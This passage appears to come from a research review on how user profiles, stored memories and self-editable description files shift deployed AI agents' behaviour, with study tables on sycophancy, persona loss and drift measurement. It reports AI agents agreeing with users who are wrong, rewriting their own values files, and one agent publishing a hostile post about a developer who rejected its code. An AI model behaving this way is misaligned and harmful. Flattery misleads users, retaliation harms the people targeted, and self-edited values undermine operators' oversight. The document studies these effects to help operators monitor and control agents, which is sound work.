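However, a distance shows how far a model has drifted but not in which direction, so it can't distinguish a model that has become sycophantic from one that has become more considerate. Irrelevance is also a matter of judgement, and some of the drift may be reasonable adaptation. DRIFTLENS can therefore show that a profile changes something, but forecasting character also requires measuring change along a trait.

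Fang and colleagues also trained three small models to resist such facts. One method, GRPO, rewards reasoning that stays close to a reference path. The other, DPO, uses pairs of answers and favours the one that the fact didn't distract. The best result for each model came at some cost:

| Model | DTW before | Lowest DTW after | Method | A score that fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.204 | DPO | Strict instruction following, 52.9% to 46.8% |
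| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.215 | GRPO | Maths, 83.4% to 81.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.309 | 0.186 | GRPO | General knowledge, 55.3% to 50.0% |

Other scores rose, including maths for Gemma and Qwen. But some of the reduction in drift had little to do with memory, because GRPO also rewarded a fixed answer layout. Without that reward, it lowered Qwen's DTW by at most 0.007, compared with up to 0.018 with it. Human raters found that GRPO made Phi's answers more helpful, yet the share of answers free of distraction fell by 15.4 points. A lower drift score evidently doesn't guarantee that the stored fact has stopped affecting the answer. DPO raised the share of distraction-free answers by 3 to 12 points in all three models.

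### How much profiles increase agreement

Sycophancy is a clearer case, because researchers can choose situations where the user is wrong. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

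| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

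A short profile distilled from the conversations had a much larger effect on the first three models than the conversations themselves. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts. An operator who scores a memory entry should therefore score it together with the exact wording the agent puts around it. Llama's figures are less reliable than the other models' because the team had to discard 38% of the users' conversations, which made Llama produce gibberish.

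### Any profile, or this one?

Scoring each profile entry against neutral ones may work if the effect depends on particular facts. But if almost any profile makes an agent more agreeable, the neutral entries will do so too, and the comparison will hide most of the effect. The same can happen with records of finished work.

Several results suggest that the content hardly matters. In Jain and colleagues' study, the increase in agreement was not significantly linked to how well the model understood the user's personality, although 38 users are too few to rule out a moderate link. Even randomly combined conversations with no information about the user raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini.

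*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers took 1,000 questions that had already drawn a sycophantic answer and asked each one with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles drew a sycophantic answer again. Only 5.5% of the questions depended on a particular profile (at most a quarter of the profiles drew a sycophantic answer). The remaining 36.7% fell in between.

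*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a stored profile's content matters. It measures inappropriate agreement, which excludes agreement with correct claims. Each of its 3,298 test messages is designed to elicit the model's agreement with a particular kind of user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, which suggests that the mere presence of a profile did not cause the increase.

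But the effect of conversations was less specific to the user than the effect of profiles. A long conversation with a personal element raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different user. A technical conversation of the same length lowered it by 1.45 points, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

The results with profiles are compatible because the two teams started from different sets of questions. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It wrongly agrees with the user on 14 of them with any profile or none, and on 7 more only when the profile fits the question. A profile that doesn't fit then adds nothing, and one that fits adds 7 points. But a researcher who starts from the 21 questions with wrong agreement will find that the agent wrongly agrees on two thirds of them with any profile. The 57.8% may therefore include many questions on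 which the agent would be sycophantic without a profile. Testing this would require asking the same questions with no profile, with the user's own profile and with several other people's profiles.

This is probably only part of the explanation. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, nine of 13 models scored above 99 out of 100 for resisting sycophancy without a profile. The same nine scored between 26 and 65 with one. Those questions clearly did not elicit sycophancy from these models without some profile.

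The direction of the bias depends on what the profile contains. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the responses switched sides. Jain and colleagues found that political explanations moved toward a user's views only if the model could infer those views. A model can have a general tendency to side with users while the position it takes depends strongly on what the particular user prefers.

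### Scoring the entry and the whole profile

As with records of past tasks, the operator should test the whole profile against no profile as well as scoring each entry. An entry's score is useful only if some of the probe prompts touch on its subject. Like somebody else's profile in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, a fixed set of probes may show almost no effect for a fact that matters a great deal elsewhere. A language model could write a few extra probes for each new entry, in which a user with that background makes a tempting but false claim. Even then, a sycophancy direction might give the same reading for "prefers renting" and "prefers buying", since either could make the agent more agreeable. The operator would need a probe about housing to see which way the agent's advice will lean.

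The effect of retrieved memories also depends on whether the agent already has a profile of the user. On a five-point scale, Wang and colleagues estimated that a profile lowers resistance to sycophancy by 2.08 points and retrieved memories lower it by 0.56, but both together lower it by 2.31. Retrieved memories add only 0.23 when a profile is already there, so a test in an empty context would overstate their effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, the two together had more than the sum of their separate effects. Its resistance fell by 35 points on a 100-point scale with a profile, 28 with memories and 79 with both, so testing either alone would have greatly understated the risk.

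A profile's effect also depends on its distance from the user's message. The 6.97-point effect of a matching profile shrank to 3.87 points when a 32,000-token technical conversation came between the profile and the message. The operator should test the profile as far from the user's request as it will be in practice.

### Who decides which changes are wanted

The same memory can help with one task and cause harm in another. Marcus's preference for speed is a good reason to give him short replies and a quick answer about where to eat, which he may appreciate, but it doesn't justify skipping the snapshot of a live catalogue.

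A trait reading alone can't distinguish sycophancy from deserved agreement, because it may register both as agreement. The operator can instead use pairs of probes in which the user states a correct total in one and a wrong total in the other. An increase in agreement is harmless unless the total is wrong, in which case it is sycophancy.

Users can't easily notice the difference. When Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant personal details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for resisting sycophancy reached only 42.5. An agent can therefore stop mentioning a fact that still shapes its answers. In Dabas and colleagues' tests, models rarely asked for clarification before calling a tool, so the user had little chance to object.

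Whoever writes the scoring rules for later training also makes part of this decision, perhaps without noticing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rules for judging answers by values such as social harmony. Those rules rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. A small Llama model trained with rules for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training with rules for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, while 20 random values moved agreement in both directions.

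Wang and colleagues recommend telling users when an agent draws on their profile, and letting them opt out or delete memories. That is sensible for tone, length and choices that affect only the user. But a damaged catalogue would harm Marcus's employer, so his preferences shouldn't determine how carefully the agent handles it. The operator should set limits on behalf of the people who would be harmed, and enforce them outside the model where possible. For example, if the merge tool always took a snapshot of a live catalogue, the agent couldn't skip that step because of a stored memory.

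## Agents that rewrite their own description

Some agents can edit the text that describes them, as well as save facts about users. An operator can easily see such an edit, but its effect is harder to predict, because the agent reads the new description together with everything it has already saved.

### The files of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is a program that runs a language model as a persistent agent with its own accounts and tools. It defines each agent through a folder of text files. SOUL.md contains the agent's values, limits and tone; IDENTITY.md contains the name and persona it presents; and MEMORY.md contains its long-term notes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that load these files when a session starts. A session can continue through many scheduled tasks, so an edit might not take effect until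 the next session begins, which would leave time to check it.

The operator can change any of the files. An agent with write permission can also change SOUL.md, and presumably the other two. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the software developer Scott Shambaugh quotes the default SOUL.md, which invites the agent to edit it: "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

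SOUL.md can change behaviour a lot. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Four agents that differed only in SOUL.md averaged between 9 and 261 words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the default file. Four agents that used the default file but ran on other models averaged between 96 and 216. But each condition had only one agent, and the lowest average came from an agent whose file included an instruction to speak rarely. The four agents with non-default files also received a scheduled instruction to follow SOUL.md, while the agents in the model comparison were instructed only to engage with the platform.

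### A hostile post and an unproven edit

Wilson and colleagues denied their agents write access to SOUL.md because of an incident in February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library that Shambaugh helps maintain. He closed the request because the project requires a human in the loop for new code. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

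Wilson and colleagues cite the incident as a documented case of personality drift in agents that can edit SOUL.md. Shambaugh's own claim was weaker. He said that a person might have ordered the post or written retaliation into SOUL.md, or that the behaviour might have emerged from a file that the agent could also edit. He did not claim to know that the second had happened.

In his illustration of the second explanation, the operator describes the agent as a specialist in scientific coding, and the default text adds that it should be helpful, resourceful and opinionated. The agent then treats the rejection as an attack on its purpose. This can happen without any edit to the description.

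The operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" and said he had rotated between several models. He also claimed that he neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, which could be true even if he had earlier put combative instructions into SOUL.md.

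| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| An agent's account submitted code, and a post attacking Shambaugh followed his refusal | Public record |
| The agent ran on OpenClaw with several models in turn | The operator's account |
| Nobody ordered the post | The operator's claim |
| The agent had edited SOUL.md | A possibility that Shambaugh raised |
| An edit caused the post | An inference from that possibility |

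To test the last claim, a researcher would need dated copies of SOUL.md and the agent's memory, and a record of which model was running. They could then replay the rejection many times with each version of SOUL.md.

### Editing a description and putting it back

Tallam's experiment, introduced earlier, compared versions of an agent's description, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The original description called for care, clarifying questions and openness about uncertainty, and the edited one for short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was in place, a user who wanted speed sent the agent five messages, writing in one that the team "hates long analysis". The agent decided what to save.

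Tallam then gave the agent five tasks with incomplete information, such as advising on an odd payment request that was too small to trigger a manual review. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the table gives the averages:

| Condition | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive trait | Match with current description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control: original description, no memories | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
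| Edit only: edited description, no memories | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit plus memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted: original description, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

After the description was restored, 65% of the shift in bias to action remained, as did 94% of the shifts in both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. The figure reported earlier for the decisive trait was 68%. A reader of the restored description would have expected a careful agent, but the agent's answers matched the description poorly, scoring 3.6 out of 7.

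It is less clear that the edit caused the lasting change. The user had asked for fast, confident answers, and an agent that kept its original description throughout might have saved the same requests. Tallam didn't test such an agent. If it had also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect. The experiment therefore shows that memories can outweigh a restored description, but not that the edited description produced those memories.

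The experiment was also small and used only one scaffold (the software around the model). The judge received the current description along with each answer, which could have influenced its ratings.

### A second test with fixed memories

Tallam followed up with a pilot on two models, ten tasks and three runs of each, without a judge. It measured how far each answer's text embedding lay from that of the control answer, as one minus their cosine similarity:

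| Model | Edit only | Edit plus memory | Reverted, memories kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 |

On average, the distance after restoring the description was 78% of the distance with the edit and memories for GPT-4o-mini, and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The memories were 50 fixed questions and answers about software that Tallam had prepared in advance, and neither model wrote any of them. An agent with its original description restored therefore received the same input as an agent that had always had that description and was given the same items, so the last column measures the effect of those items, not a remnant of the edit.

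Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate lasting effects of memory from the effect of any added context, and plans a larger study. The distances also include ordinary variation between answers, since a second control answer to the same prompt would have differed somewhat from the first. The control's distance is zero only because Tallam compared each control answer with itself.

The pilot does show how a memory's form can matter. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters with the original description alone and 575 with the 50 items added. The items were brief, and the model presumably copied their style. None of them asked for short answers, so an operator who checked them for instructions would have found nothing to explain the change.

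### What agents choose to change

In Tallam's experiments, the researcher wrote the edit. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies edits that agents make themselves. It places 25 agents in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone. Each agent has a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current profile that starts as a copy of it. The agent sees both profiles at every turn but can edit only the current one.

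The agent's main chance to revise itself comes during reflection. It rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10, and reflection begins when the ratings add up to a threshold. The agent then sees both profiles and its most important memories, and decides whether to make changes.

Ng and colleagues measure identity change by comparing the lists of moral boundaries in the two profiles. They count a removed line and an added line as one modified boundary if the wording is similar enough. One test divides the number of words the lines share by the number of distinct words across the two, and requires a result of at least 0.8. For example, a character called Dross starts with the boundary "I will not kill someone who is no threat to me", which has 11 distinct words. Changing "kill" to "kill or harm" adds two, so the similarity is 11/13, or 0.85. The pair must also pass a word-order test.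 A keyword program, with some corrections by hand, then sorts the remaining changes into three groups, including boundaries that protect others.

The team ran the simulation once at each of three thresholds, for 40 turns:

| Reflection threshold | Agents that revised their profile, out of 25 | Average turn of the first revision | Agents alive at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
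| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

A lower threshold led to more and earlier revisions, as expected when agents get more chances to revise. Many agents died before they could reflect, so the figures don't measure how often a surviving agent would change. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models might revise more often or differently.

The prompt also affects how often agents edit themselves. At each reflection, these agents read that most reflections change nothing and that this is the expected outcome. OpenClaw's default file encourages the agent to update itself, so OpenClaw agents may edit themselves more often.

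In nine longer runs, agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Showing an agent its old and new versions of itself side by side may prompt that kind of language, so these additions may not mean that the agents were becoming more honest.

Counting edits can also mislead. In one run, characters designed to be ruthless gained nine boundaries overall. After Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and classified the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protect others was only one.

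The measure covers an agent's text but not its actions. Hale, a trader who profits from scarcity, revised his profile five times in one run without completing a trade. Ng and colleagues stress that a revised boundary doesn't show that the agent's actions changed. The simulation recorded both the text and the actions, so later work could compare them.

### A description missing from the prompt

An agent can also lose its persona when nobody has edited the file. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an investigation of a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 through a customised version of OpenClaw. In February 2026, Paul's user sent a greeting after a series of automatic "heartbeat" checks, which wake the agent to see if anything needs doing. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else.

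A software fault caused the failures. The program sent the persona when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although it kept the conversation history. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated checks had weakened the persona, but when the persona stayed in the system prompt throughout, there were no failures in 46 tests, including a replay of the original conversation.

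Fraile Navarro then used the fault as an experiment. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that its user was writing to it, or leaked the code word meant for automatic checks.

| Persona in the system prompt | What came before or with the test message | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At every turn | 1 to 15 automatic checks | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
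| At the first turn only | 1 to 15 automatic checks | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| At the first turn only | A conversation rich in details of the persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Restored for the test message | Automatic checks | 10 of 10 answered as Paul |
| At the first turn only | A test message that didn't mention Paul | 0 of 10 treated Paul as someone else, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked |

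One automatic check was enough to cause failures in all ten sessions that had one, and adding more checks did not raise the failure rate. But after a detailed conversation with a person, the agent continued as Paul without the description. The two kinds of history differed in both their content and who produced them, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

The last row shows that the change can go unnoticed. The agents in that test behaved normally until somebody asked who they were. Correcting an agent often only hid the problem. After the user pointed out that they were already talking, 13 of 37 affected agents resumed ordinary conversation. In follow-up tests, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered who they were, and only one identified primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona in the prompt. (These counts use a coding scheme that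 Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

Restoring the description worked for Paul but not for Tallam's agent, probably because the rest of the context differed. Paul's history contained the persona and some routine checks, neither of which favoured a different character. Tallam's agent had saved requests for the behaviour that its restored description discouraged. This explanation is tentative because one study measured who the agent says it is and the other measured how decisive its advice is.

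### Scoring the edit together with the store

None of these studies measured activations, so how well a projection would forecast the effect of an edit is unknown. Tallam's behavioural scores do show why a test in an empty context isn't enough. Rearranged, the scores for the decisive trait are:

| | No memories | With memories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original description | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |

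The edit raised the score by 5.0 points without memories but by only 1.6 with them, because the memories had already made the agent decisive. An operator who tested the edit in an empty context would have overestimated both its immediate effect and how much undoing it would help. Some of the difference may come from the scale, which had a maximum of 7.

The memories can also make an edit more harmful. Suppose the invoice agent from earlier adds "Act on what you know about the user without asking" to its description. This might only spare the user a few questions if the memory store is empty, but if the store contains the instruction to accept the user's figures, it could make the agent approve wrong totals without comment.

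The operator can adapt the scoring procedure for memory entries by comparing the old and new descriptions on the same probe prompts, with the current store in place both times. Let s(D, M) be the average projection on a trait direction with description D and store M. If the agent changes D to D′, the predicted immediate shift is

s(D′, M) − s(D, M)

It does not need to be weighted by the chance of retrieval, because the agent loads its description in every session. Many edits in the desert simulation were prohibitions, such as promises not to lie to oneself. Like memory entries that forbid something, these need an opposite statement as a second control.

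When an agent edits its description, testing the effect on behaviour directly may be practical. Such edits are probably much rarer than memory writes, and a test with the usual 200 questions takes 400 answers per trait, half with the old description and half with the new. The projection would then mainly be useful for checking many traits at once and deciding which need the full test.

The operator should also compare each new description with the first one, because small edits can add up as nightly weight updates do. The fixed profile in Ng and colleagues' simulation would provide a reference for this comparison. If the operator switches models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, each model needs its own trait directions and calibration.

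Comparing files would have missed Paul's problem, because the persona disappeared from the prompt but stayed in the file. The operator should check that every request to the model contains the approved description, which a simple text comparison can do. A trait alarm might not help. If Paul's reversion to Claude moved its activations toward the default assistant, which is plausible but untested, an alarm for drift away from the assistant would score the change as an improvement.

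### Forecasting what remains after an edit is undone

A new description can also change what the agent saves, and those memories remain after the operator restores the old text. If the store has grown from M to M′ by then, the share of the shift that remains is

[s(D, M′) − s(D, M)] / [s(D′, M′) − s(D, M)]

With Tallam's trait scores in place of projections, this gives the 68% reported earlier.

To estimate this before approving an edit, the operator could run two copies of the agent through the same recent tasks, one with each description, and let both save memories. The operator could then give both copies the original description, keep their saved memories, and compare them to see how much of the lasting change comes from the edit. The unedited copy provides the comparison missing from Tallam's experiment, an agent that receives the same messages without the edit. This test takes more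 work than a single reading, and a short trial could miss memories that the agent would only save later.

Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee. The score multiplies three numbers: how often the part changes, how much it influences the rest of the agent, and one minus its reversibility. It then divides the product by the sum of 0.05 and how easily people can observe the part. The inputs range from 0 to 1, and Tallam chose their values for illustration. A self-description scores 0.02 and memory scores 0.61.

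The low score for a self-description is based on a reversibility of 0.95, which is reasonable for the file but not for the behaviour. In Tallam's own experiment, restoring the description undid only 32% of the shift in the decisive trait. Replacing 0.95 with 0.32 raises the score from 0.02 to 0.32.

The operator could make edits easier to undo reliably by saving the description and the memory store together, and labeling each new memory with the version of the description in use at the time. Restoring both would bring back the earlier agent, as long as its weights had not changed, but would also discard useful facts learned since. With the labels, the operator could instead review only the memories saved under the rejected description and keep those that don't shift the trait. The operator should then test the remaining store as a whole.
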